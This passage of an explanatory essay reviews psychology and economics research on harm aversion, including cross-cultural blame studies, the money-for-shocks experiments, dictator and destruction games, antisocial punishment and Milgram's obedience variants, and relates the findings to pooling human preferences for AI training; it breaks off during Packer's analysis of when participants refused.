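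Participants heard short stories about wrongdoing. In one, a man puts insecticide in a local water source, either knowing that it is poisonous or believing that it is safe. In others, a man takes someone else's bag or punches a stranger.

Live Science's *Right or Wrong?* reports that, across all ten societies, people judged intentional wrongs about five times as severely as accidental ones. But societies differed widely. People in Los Angeles treated a reasonable mistake as an almost complete excuse, while *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments* notes that people on Yasawa judged a series of wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were intentional.

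Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that this does not mean some societies simply ignore intentions. In the 2016 data, disagreement between societies about how bad particular wrongs were, such as theft or poisoning, accounted for about twice as much variation as disagreement about how much intent mattered. Every society accepted some reasons for hitting a man, including self-defence. In a separate experiment, a prompt to focus on a character's thoughts influenced people on Yasawa more than it influenced Indo-Fijians or North Americans. The Yasawans' usual judgements may therefore reflect what they attend to more than a settled view that intentions are irrelevant.

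People disagree about whether someone who poisons the well by mistake deserves blame, but they can still agree that poisoning it is bad. Blame can make it seem acceptable to harm the person blamed. Barrett and Saxe describe a search of ethnographic records in which 16 of 38 societies had some rule, usually about killing, that set the same punishment or compensation whatever the offender had intended. Of 71 societies with relevant records, 45 showed evidence of collective guilt, in which a group is held responsible for what one member did. Under some customs of blood revenge, even an accidental death entitles the victim's family to kill in return.

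### Harm by and to outsiders

In *Does it matter who harmed whom?* (2023), McKee, Kim and colleagues tested whether people judge the same harm differently when it involves outsiders. They surveyed 6,354 people in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read four short stories about either physical harm, such as a woman pouring hot coffee on a man for insulting her, or emotional harm, such as a woman mocking a man whose girlfriend had left him.

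The researchers varied whether the person doing the harm and the victim were insiders, such as family members, or outsiders, such as strangers. Participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, from 1 to 100, and how close they felt to each person in the story. The table gives the ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts for Brazilians who feel equally close to both:

| Who harms whom | Physical harm | Emotional harm |
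|---|---|---|
| Insider harms insider | 91.6 | 83.8 |
| Insider harms outsider | 91.7 | 87.3 |
| Outsider harms insider | 95.5 | 86.8 |
| Outsider harms outsider | 89.3 | 81.9 |

McKee and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that people are harsher on outsiders who do harm and more concerned about insiders who suffer it. When an outsider does the harm, people judge it more severely if the victim is an insider, by 6 points for physical harm and 5 for emotional harm. When an insider does it, the victim's group makes almost no difference for physical harm, and people judge emotional harm more severely if the victim is an outsider.

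Closeness to the victim or offender can matter more. For emotional harm between two insiders, the predicted rating is about 30 points lower for someone who feels much closer to the offender than for someone who feels much closer to the victim. For physical harm, the difference is about 15 points.

The researchers expected collectivist countries to differ from individualist ones, but found no such pattern. Compared with Brazil, ratings of physical harm were about 16 points lower in China and about 8 points lower in the United States. Still, people in all six countries condemned these acts. Among people equally close to both parties, the lowest predicted rating was about 66 out of 100, for Americans judging emotional harm between outsiders.

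This reassurance is limited, because the outsiders in these stories were not enemies or members of a despised group. McKee and colleagues cite a study of death sentences in the US state of Georgia, where hostility or indifference towards a group could have had more influence. Even after its researchers allowed for 39 nonracial factors, people accused of killing a white person were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as people accused of killing a black person.

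*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small societies and two large ones tended to judge wrongs less severely when they happened long ago or far away, or when local authorities approved of them. Distance is therefore likely to weaken the distaste for harm that protects people whose preferences are not in the pool, such as those in another country.

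### When hurting someone feels like a duty

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most people who commit violence feel that it is morally right, and often that it is required. In their view, people use violence to regulate their relationships, as when a parent beats a child to enforce obedience or a man attacks someone to avenge his brother. The man may find the attack distressing and still believe it would be wrong not to take revenge.

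Blood revenge fits this account well. Violent people have an obvious motive to call their actions justified, so any individual offender's explanation may be an excuse. But that motive doesn't easily explain customs under which a whole community, including people who gain nothing from the revenge, recognises a family's right to it.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein seem to take an opposing view. In their theory of dyadic morality, people everywhere judge an act by comparing it with a template of someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. The more harm people perceive, the more immoral the act seems to them, even if an observer from elsewhere would see no harm.

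Other psychologists think morality has several separate foundations. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews evidence that people from Asian countries give more weight to loyalty and purity than Westerners do. Gray and Schein would reply that people who condemn disloyalty or impurity also believe it hurts someone.

Barrett and Saxe describe a case that gives this reply some support. In many parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest causes failed crops, miscarriages and the deaths of children. The rule against incest is therefore also about harm, though a visitor might see it as a rule about purity. But people there believe that disaster follows even if the couple did not know they were related, which fits poorly with a template that includes an intentional wrongdoer. People may also have condemned incest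 first and blamed disasters on it later.

The disagreement with Fiske and Rai is smaller than it first appears, because a man avenging his brother can see the killer as the person who did harm and the revenge as the proper response. If Gray and Schein are right, concern about harm lies behind nearly all moral judgement. That seems to support premise 1, but the same concern can lead people to hurt whoever they hold responsible, even for a disaster that person did not cause.

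Hypothetical judgements are therefore good evidence that people widely regard harm as bad, but much weaker evidence that they agree on when it is justified. People disagree about whether saving five people justifies killing one and whether a mistake excuses causing a death, and such disagreements carry over into views on punishment. No one in these studies had to give anything up for their answer, and in the £20 experiment, hypothetical answers were a poor guide to what people did with real money.

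## Experiments in which people trade money against a stranger's pain

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) used choices between money and electric shocks to measure how much money people would give up to spare a stranger pain, and how much to spare themselves.

### How the experiment works

The researchers first measured each volunteer's pain threshold and set a shock that they found mildly painful but tolerable. They then randomly made one member of each pair the decider and the other the receiver, without telling either who their partner was.

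The decider sat alone at a computer and made about 150 choices between a smaller sum of money with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more shocks, such as £10 with 7 shocks or £15 with 10. The decider always got the money. In half of the choices the decider would get the shocks, and in the other half the receiver would get them, at a strength matched to the receiver's threshold. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

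Deciders knew their choices would stay secret, so concern about reputation is a less likely explanation for reluctance here than in the trolley surveys. The receiver had done nothing to the deciders, and nobody told them to shock anyone.

Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* reports that the 80 deciders gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the stranger. To add shocks, they wanted an average of 30p for each one they received and 50p for each one the stranger received. Researchers call this pattern hyperaltruism because people gave a stranger's pain more weight than their own, while ordinary altruism would only require giving it some weight.

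### The model, with one choice worked through

Crockett's team summarised each person's choices with a formula. Yu and colleagues give a simple version:

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

V is the value the decider places on the option with more shocks. Δm is the extra money in pounds, and Δs is the number of extra shocks. The weight κ (kappa) measures harm aversion. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny, while someone with a κ close to 1 would give up a lot of money to avoid a single shock. Each person has two weights, κ_self for their own shocks and κ_other for the stranger's.

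V is zero when the pay per extra shock equals κ / (1 − κ) pounds, which is therefore the person's price. A second formula allows for inconsistent choices:

P(more shocks) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bV))

P is the probability that the decider chooses the option with more shocks, and b measures how closely their choices follow V. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula used in preference learning.

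In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) repeated the task to test two drugs, and their results give us realistic weights. In one of their studies, people who took a placebo put an average price of 35p on a shock to themselves and 44p on a shock to the stranger. These prices correspond to a κ_self of about 0.26 and a κ_other of about 0.31.

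Suppose someone with these weights can earn an extra £4 for 10 extra shocks, or 40p per shock. If they receive the shocks themselves, V is 0.74 × 4 − 0.26 × 10, or 0.36. If the stranger receives them, V is 0.69 × 4 − 0.31 × 10, or −0.34. With b set at 5 for illustration, the person would accept about 86% of the time when the shocks go to them and about 15% when they go to the stranger.

The 2015 model also includes a factor for loss aversion, λ (lambda), because people often mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. This factor multiplies Δm when the decider would lose money and Δs when the number of shocks would rise. With λ included, the model correctly predicted about 85% of choices.

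### How many people put the stranger first

In the two placebo groups of 2015, with 46 and 43 people, deciders would pay an average of about 10p more per shock to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, but individuals varied considerably. We can estimate the spread from the published test results, because they depend on how much people differ. If the differences follow a bell curve, 62% of the first group and 64% of the second gave the stranger's pain more weight than their own, and more than a third of each group did the reverse.

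Other laboratories have found a similar pattern. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, tested 63 people at a Californian university, with an average age of just under 20. Participants turned down more offers when the shocks would go to someone else rather than to themselves. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found the same tendency in 80 people at Peking University. The same rough calculation suggests that 66% of the Californian group and 67% of the Chinese group showed this tendency. The samples are small, but their results are close, and "most people" seems to mean about two in three.

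A person's price can also change. In the 2015 experiments, people who took a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, put the price of a shock to themselves at 60p instead of 35p, and of a shock to the stranger at 73p instead of 44p. People who took levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, did not clearly give the stranger's pain more weight than their own, although this effect was weaker. Neither drug changed how much pain people could bear.

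Zhang and colleagues changed the description of the money instead. In half of the choices, the more painful option let deciders lose less money rather than gain more. In those choices, people no longer gave the stranger's pain additional weight, and they chose the more painful option more often overall. In a second study, with 46 people, a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, restored the additional weight and made people more likely to see the task as harming someone. People may therefore protect a stranger less when they are trying to avoid a loss than when they stand to profit, perhaps because they no longer think of what they are doing as harm.

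### When the money goes to someone else

In the original experiment, the decider always got the money. Volz and colleagues varied who got the money as well as who got the shocks, and gave participants the same 100 offers in each of four conditions. The next participant actually received the money and shocks assigned to them.

People accepted the fewest offers when they would take the shocks and the other person would get the money, and significantly more when these roles were reversed. They therefore caused a stranger more pain for their own profit than they would bear for the stranger's profit. People weigh others' pain above their own when they get the money themselves, but they weigh their own pain more when the stranger gets it.

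People who gave up a lot of money to spare a stranger from shocks were no more likely than others to take shocks on a stranger's behalf. The deciders in the 2014 experiment also gave only 20% of their winnings to charity, on average, when the researchers invited them to donate.

People demand more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Crockett's team suggest this is because people know how bad a shock feels to them but can only guess how bad it feels to someone else, so they err on the side of caution. In their experiments, the people who hesitated longest over the stranger's shocks also protected the stranger most. Volz and colleagues reply that uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, since a person who cared nothing for the stranger would have no reason to be cautious.

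Another possibility is that people value money less when they get it by hurting someone. Yu and colleagues describe brain scans that support this view. In people who favoured the stranger more strongly, a region that responds to rewards reacted less to profits from the stranger's pain than to profits from their own pain. Activity in regions that respond to pain did not predict who would favour the stranger.

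Tainted profit cannot explain all of the reluctance either, because participants in California were also more cautious when the other person would get both the shocks and the money. Both explanations are probably partly true, and each suggests a way the reluctance could weaken. The person deciding might become confident that the victim can tolerate the pain, or might find a use for the money that stops it from feeling tainted.

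In *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* (2022), Siegel, van der Plas and colleagues sent some of the money to a children's cancer charity. People were more willing to accept money in exchange for shocks to a stranger when it went to the charity than when they kept it. Observers also thought such choices more praiseworthy. This may be a reasonable judgement, since the money could do more good there, but a good cause doesn't reduce the pain of the person who gets the shocks. If developers pooled the observers' ratings, the result would allow more harm whenever someone could point to a worthy purpose.

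### Real money and imagined money

In these results, people put a high value on sparing a stranger pain. The £20 experiment seems to contradict them, because everyone in it kept some money even though doing so hurt a stranger.

Much of the answer is the price of cancelling a shock. Participants could spend each pound on cancelling a shock or keep it and have it multiplied by up to ten. If every whole-number multiple from one to ten was equally likely, a pound kept was worth £5.50 on average, more than 12 times the 44p average in the placebo group. Participants gave up about 37p per round, which would have been worth about £2 to them. The comparison is rough because the shocks in the two experiments differed, but participants in the £20 experiment were clearly not indifferent to the stranger, since they paid a fair amount to reduce the pain, even though they still let a good deal of it happen.

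The shocks were fake, and participants might have suspected this. The stranger worked for the researchers, and the supposedly live video of a hand reacting to each shock was a recording. But FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who had serious doubts. Among the 20 who remained, the 15 who believed in the shocks most firmly kept £11.75 on average, only slightly less than the group as a whole. Participants also held themselves more responsible for the pain than the experimenter or anyone else, rating their own responsibility at 6.35 on an eight-point scale.

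Imagined choices predicted behaviour poorly in that experiment, but they may still show which people are more reluctant than others to cause harm. For *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020), Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues gave 325 Americans an online version of the shock task with imaginary money and shocks. People who described themselves as more emotionally reactive were more averse to harming others for profit.

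People also blame others for choices they would make themselves. Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, studied 61 people who had completed the real shock task. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy someone else would be for choosing the more harmful option in each choice, without knowing that they had faced the same choices before. By the researchers' measure, 97% showed some hypocrisy.

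That figure sounds worse than it is, because the measure counts even slight blame for an occasional lapse. It multiplies the blame a person assigns to a choice by the probability that they would make it themselves, then adds up the results. The amount of hypocrisy varied widely, but the finding still gives developers a reason to expect that people who rate responses for an AI system will often apply a stricter standard than they live by. This hypocrisy could be useful, because raters would then tolerate less harm in the responses than in their own behaviour.

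The stricter standard has limits, however. Yu and colleagues report that people assigned less blame for the same number of shocks when the person who chose them made more money, even though those assigning blame would get none of it.

### Averse to harm, at a price

In the model, people with a κ_other between 0 and 1 dislike hurting the stranger but would do it for enough money, and only someone with a κ_other of 1 would refuse every offer. The person in the worked example would usually turn down £4 for giving the stranger 10 extra shocks. With the same harm aversion, they would almost always choose £15 with 10 shocks over £10 with 7, which pays an extra £1.67 for each extra shock.

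The average price also says little about how many people would accept a particular offer. Imagine 100 people who always follow their prices. Sixty would give a stranger a shock for 20p, 30 would want 50p, and 10 would want £1.70. Their average price is 44p, the same as in the placebo group, but the share choosing harm depends on the pay:

| Pay per shock | Share choosing harm |
|---|---|
| 10p | 0% |
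| 30p | 60% |
| 60p | 90% |
| £2 | 100% |

A clear majority accepts 30p, well below the average price of 44p, because a few very reluctant people pull the average up. A majority vote would therefore approve the shocks, and preference learning would magnify that majority. A rule that added up the amounts would reject them, because the 100 people would receive £30 in total for shocks they price at £44.

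## Economic games in which people give, take, destroy and punish

In the shock experiments, people who hurt a stranger got money for it. Economists have designed games in which hurting someone earns nothing or costs money, so anyone who does it must have another reason. Other games let people give money away, and these provide much of the evidence for human kindness.

### Giving to a stranger

In the dictator game, one player gets a sum of money, such as £10, and decides how much to pass to an anonymous second player, who has no say. Someone who cares only about money keeps all £10. *Dictator Games* (Engel, 2011) combined results from more than 600 versions of the game and found that people gave about 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave everything.

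Many of those players were students in rich countries. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the related ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies. In this game, neither player gets anything if the second player rejects the first player's offer. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who work mostly within their own families, to 58% in the Indonesian village of Lamalera, where large crews hunt whales and share the catch. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working with people outside the family.

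People may make generous offers in the ultimatum game only because they fear rejection. Henrich and colleagues therefore included the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, in a later project, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). Average gifts ranged from 26% of the money among the Hadza to 47% in rural Missouri. People gave more if their community bought more of its food, or if they followed a world religion such as Christianity or Islam. These are correlations, but they suggest that people partly learn how to treat strangers from the society they live in.

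### When taking is allowed

Someone who gives nothing in the dictator game leaves the other player no worse off, so the game reveals little about harm. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List let dictators take money as well as give it. Both players started with $5, and the dictator had another $5 to share or keep.

When dictators could only give money, 71% gave some. The share was 35% in a group that could also take $1 from the other player, and 10% in a group that could take all $5.

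This is hard to explain if people give only because they want the other player to have more money. Someone who would rather give $2 than nothing can still give $2 when a new option lets them take $1. But the new option makes giving nothing look fairly decent, because it now means leaving the other player's $5 alone rather than making the meanest choice available.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator Game Giving*, found a similar pattern and argued that people look to the available options for clues about how they are supposed to behave. If so, the usual dictator game exaggerates kindness, because the only way to be unkind in it is to keep the money.

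When both players in List's experiment had worked for their money, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 6% gave any away. People who are not especially generous can still respect what someone else has earned, so List's results do not show that most people will take whatever they can.

### Paying to destroy

In the joy-of-destruction game, each of two players can destroy part of the other's money. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, used a version in which both players start with 10 Namibian dollars and can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's. They choose once, at the same time and anonymously. A player's own earnings are:

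| | Partner does not destroy | Partner destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Player does not destroy | 10 | 5 |
| Player destroys | 9 | 4 |

Destroying costs the player a dollar whatever the partner does. Both start with the same amount, so the partner has no unfair advantage for the player to correct.

Ibanez and Saadaoui (2022), in *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, ran the game with the same proportions in Montpellier. Of 172 people, 18 (10.5%) paid to destroy half of their partner's money. Participants had first seen pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures, but the pictures made no clear difference to how many people destroyed money.

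Those victims would know that their partner was responsible. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) added a chance that the money would disappear anyway, so the victim could not be sure. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments by Jeon and Mago (2026), 25.8% of people destroyed money in this hidden version, compared with 10% in the open one.

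The difference was even larger in the original game, which Abbink and Sadrieh ran with 40 Dutch students (*The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, 2008). Destruction was free, and the same pairs played for eight or ten rounds. Players destroyed their partner's money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see it, and in 39.4% when a random loss helped to hide it. These are shares of decisions, so a few persistent players may account for much of the destruction.

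The random loss only partly hid deliberate destruction. It ranged from nothing to €1.60 in steps of 10 cents, so a player who destroyed the maximum of 80 cents had a 47% chance of producing a total loss too large for chance alone to explain, compared with 6% for a player who destroyed only 10 cents.

People can also be more destructive when a group hides their individual choices. Jeon and Mago describe experiments in *Nastiness in Groups*, by Bauer and colleagues, with more than 10,000 people. Destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to them. It fell markedly when the group had to discuss and justify its choice. People who rate chatbot responses or vote in secret also usually make untraceable choices as part of a group, though they have less reason to feel that their own choice will hurt anyone.

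### Spite or fear

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, but they acknowledge that players may have expected their partners to destroy too. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56% of those who destroyed expected their partner to do the same, compared with 86% in the open version. Both players chose at the same time, so destroying could not protect a player's own money and could only ensure that they were not the only one to lose money.

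Researchers can remove this fear by giving only one player the power to destroy. In the experiments of this kind that Jeon and Mago review, Abbink and de Haan found no destruction, Simunovic and colleagues found 4%, Chowdhury and colleagues 11%, and Kessler and colleagues 15.5%. A small share of people therefore seem willing to hurt a harmless stranger with nothing to gain, though the share varies by experiment.

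Fear can turn that minority into a majority. Abbink and de Haan also ran a version in which either player could pay to disable the other and wipe out their earnings, so whoever struck first was safe. The destruction rate rose from zero to 77.8%. In Simunovic's simpler version, about half struck first, but mainly to be safe, since most of them chose a defence instead when one was available.

### Scarcity and local norms

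Prediger and colleagues ran their game with 120 herders in southern Namibia who shared a language, ethnicity and religion but lived in two areas with very different pasture. Where grazing was scarce, 40% destroyed their partner's money, compared with 23.3% where it was more plentiful. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for herd size, which suggests that poverty alone does not explain it.

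Some of the herders were retaliating for harm they expected from their partner. Among those who expected their partner to destroy, 93% in the poorer area and 69% in the richer one did so themselves. But the areas also differed among herders who expected no harm, with 22% destroying in the poorer area and 7% in the richer one. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people who compete for scarce grazing are more likely to see a stranger as a rival.

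Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, report more destruction in Namibia than in Ukraine, and describe the Namibian areas as having low and high rainfall. But Prediger and colleagues divided the areas by how much pasture grew there, a difference they attribute to soil. Because the herders had not caused the scarcity and few had moved between the areas, comparing the areas is much more informative about scarcity than comparing Namibia with Ukraine, two countries that differ in many other ways.

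People are also influenced by what those around them do. In a study by Bauer and colleagues in eastern Slovakia, which Jeon and Mago describe, adolescents who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers were peaceful, the discrimination almost disappeared. If the preferences of such people were pooled, their hostility towards a minority could look much weaker or stronger depending on what they had recently seen others do.

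### Punishing people who contribute

Destroying money can also be useful. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, studied this using a public goods game with 16 groups of students in cities around the world. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who contributed nothing.

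If everyone contributes 20, the project pays each player 0.4 × 80, or 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, they each keep 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project pays everyone 24, so the three contributors have 24 each and the fourth, a free-rider, has 44.

Players then see what the others contributed and can pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target. If each of the three contributors spends 3 tokens on the free-rider, they end up with 21 each and the free-rider drops from 44 to 17. Free-riding is no longer profitable, which gives the free-rider a reason to contribute in the next round.

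The free-rider can also punish. Spending 5 tokens to punish one of the contributors would reduce that person's 24 tokens to 9. This is antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

Punishment of people who cooperated was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities it was severe enough to cancel out punishment's usual benefit to cooperation.

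Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation. Vollan and Pröpper explain in *Self governance under weak rule of law* that civic norms were measured with survey questions about evading tax, claiming benefits dishonestly and dodging fares. With only 16 groups, all of them students, the punishment study could not separate the effects of the rule of law and civic norms from those of other differences between the countries.

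The motives are also uncertain. Free-riders may be taking revenge for punishment they have received or expect to receive from contributors. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* suggests another explanation, that people differ in how much their well-being depends on their rank within their group, as opposed to the group's success. Someone who cares mainly about rank can gain by punishing a contributor, even though the group loses.

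People can cooperate even where the rule of law is weak. Vollan and Pröpper had forest users in one such place, the Kavango region of Namibia, play a game about cutting timber. Antisocial punishment occurred there too, but people still managed the forest cooperatively, and did better when they punished one another than when the government intervened.

### How common are malevolent traits?

People who destroy money for nothing might be psychopaths or sadists. Psychopathy combines callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García and colleagues, 2021) combined earlier studies and estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy, but only 1.2% according to the strictest standard test. *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathic Traits in the Household Population of Great Britain* (Coid and colleagues, 2009) found a rate of 0.6%.

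Estimates of how common psychopathy is vary mostly because researchers set different cutoffs for traits that are a matter of degree. Estimates for sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, are even less certain, because psychiatrists no longer recognise a general sadistic personality disorder and questionnaires rely on people to admit to something shameful.

Even the highest of these estimates for psychopathy is less than half the share of players who destroyed money in Montpellier, so even if every psychopath did so, most of those who destroyed money would not be psychopaths. Ibanez and Saadaoui did find that personality made a difference. Each extra point on a five-point scale of Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, raised the probability of destroying money by about 9 percentage points. The probability also rose by about 5 percentage points for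 each additional person in ten whom a player expected to destroy money.

In Namibia, 37 of the 38 herders who destroyed their partner's money also cooperated in a separate public goods game by contributing to the common project. Those who destroyed contributed an average of 51% of their money, compared with 43% for those who did not, although this difference could be due to chance. Excluding people with malevolent personalities from a pool would therefore probably leave much of this destructive behaviour in it.

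### What small sums can show

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people reduced someone else's earnings, for no financial gain, in 29% of decisions. The rate varied widely by game. It was 60% in vendetta games, where players take turns to steal from each other at a cost, and 14% in cooperation games with several rounds of punishment.

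In most settings, therefore, only a minority of people choose to harm others gratuitously. Secrecy and scarcity can greatly increase their share without making them a majority. Preference learning would usually suppress a harmful response that only a minority supports, but a bargaining rule could still give a hostile minority considerable power, and fear or a feud can make a majority hostile.

However, the sums in these games were small. In Montpellier, the victim lost €7.50 only if the researchers happened to choose that task for payment. In Namibia, the loss was about an eighth of a day's wage. Most people who would destroy that much of a stranger's money would presumably not burn down the stranger's house, so the figures are probably higher than the share of people who would do serious harm for no gain.

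Players may also have destroyed money because the experiment gave them little else to do. Jeon and Mago describe a study by Müller and colleagues in which giving players another activity alongside the game significantly reduced destruction. Presenting the money as the group's common property reduced destruction almost to zero.

Karakostas and colleagues found that destruction was about 15 percentage points more frequent in field experiments than in laboratory ones, after allowing for other differences, so the laboratory does not seem to make people unusually nasty. Being observed by people other than the victim reduced destruction by about the same amount, though the evidence for this was weaker. People destroyed more under pressure from an authority.

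## Obedience experiments: hurting a stranger on instruction

In the games, players destroyed more of other people's money when an authority pressed them to. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied much heavier pressure from an authority at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. He ran 23 versions of one experiment, changing where people sat, who gave the orders and who else was in the room. The share of participants who obeyed to the end ranged from almost none to almost all.

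### The procedure

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) describes the first version of his experiment. He advertised for volunteers for a memory study and recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, including postal clerks, engineers and labourers. Each man received $4.50 and could keep it whatever happened after he arrived.

Each man met a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The real volunteer and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role and the accountant became the learner. The experimenter strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

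The participant sat at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". After feeling a 45-volt shock himself, the participant read out pairs of words and tested the learner's memory of them. He had to give a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for every right one, and received no shocks.

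In this version the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter asked him to continue, then said the experiment required it, then that it was essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If he still refused, the session ended.

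Of the 40 men, 26 gave every shock up to 450 volts. Many sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 laughed nervously. Their distress suggests that they were averse to giving the shocks, but most continued to the end.

Hardly anyone expected so many people to obey. Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many of 100 Americans would give the final shock. Their average guess was 1.2, and the highest was 3. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, report that the share who did so in the standard version was 500 times what psychiatrists had estimated. That means the psychiatrists expected about one person in 800 to do it. Because everyone guessed too low, pooling more guesses would not have corrected the error.

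### From 1 in 40 to 37 in 40

Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of the 23 versions and found that 323 of 740 participants, or 43.6%, went to 450 volts. That average depends heavily on which versions Milgram chose to run. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) also cites historical work suggesting that he refined the procedure beforehand to produce high rates of compliance. The separate results are more informative:

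| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Learner in the next room, no cries (the 1963 version) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, cries out (the standard version) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
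| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves after giving instructions | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Each figure is rough because the groups are small. With 40 people, a result of 62.5% is compatible with a true share between about 47% and 76%. Milgram also ran one version, in which the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start, with two different pairs of actors. 26 of 40 people went to the end with the first pair and 20 of 40 with the second. A gap of 15 points can therefore come from the acting or from luck, but the gaps between the top and bottom of the table are far too large for that.

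Haslam and colleagues coded each version on 14 features to find out which mattered independently of the others. Eight predicted whether people went to the end. People were more likely to do so when the experimenter told them to raise the shocks, when he stayed in the room and when no second experimenter contradicted him. They were also more likely to do so when the learner was a stranger, when he was farther away, when someone else pressed the switches and when no fellow teachers refused.

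The remaining factor was the legitimacy of the person in charge. With the other factors controlled for, people obeyed somewhat more when an apparent fellow volunteer took over from the scientist, which is the opposite of what most psychologists would predict. Only two versions of the experiment tested this, with 20 people each, and Haslam and colleagues warn that the result may be unreliable.

Explicit orders had the strongest effect. When participants could set the shock level themselves, only one in 40 (2.5%) chose the maximum, which is close to what the Yale students had predicted for the whole experiment. The students may have imagined what people would choose to do and underestimated the experimenter's influence. Still, the 2.5% leaves out anyone who chose to cause some pain at a lower level.

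One version pooled the choices of three teachers. Each proposed a shock level, and the learner was to get the lowest of the three. Two of the teachers were actors who always proposed an increase, but the participant could hold the level down alone by proposing a lower one. Only 7 of 40 participants let it rise to 450 volts. Under majority rule, the actors would have raised the level every time, but this rule let a single reluctant participant veto greater harm.

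Haslam and colleagues left out two versions because going to 450 volts in them meant disobeying the experimenter. In one, the experimenter told the participant to stop while the learner asked to go on. In the other, the experimenter and the learner swapped roles. All 40 participants stopped before the end. Participants thus stopped when the experimenter wanted them to, even when he was in the learner's role, but only a minority stopped in the standard version when an ordinary learner begged for release.

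Several factors made no clear difference to obedience once the analysis allowed for the others. Women obeyed about as often as men, and participants obeyed about as often when the learner mentioned heart trouble. Milgram also moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, where 47.5% went to the end. The drop from Yale is about as large as the one between the two pairs of actors, though textbooks often cite it as evidence that a university's prestige increases obedience.

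### The moment people stop

In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Packer (2008) examined when people refused to continue in eight versions of the experiment. In all eight, they were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked the experimenter to let him go. Versions with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, but not at any other voltage. The learner's increasingly severe cries of pain were not associated with refusal.

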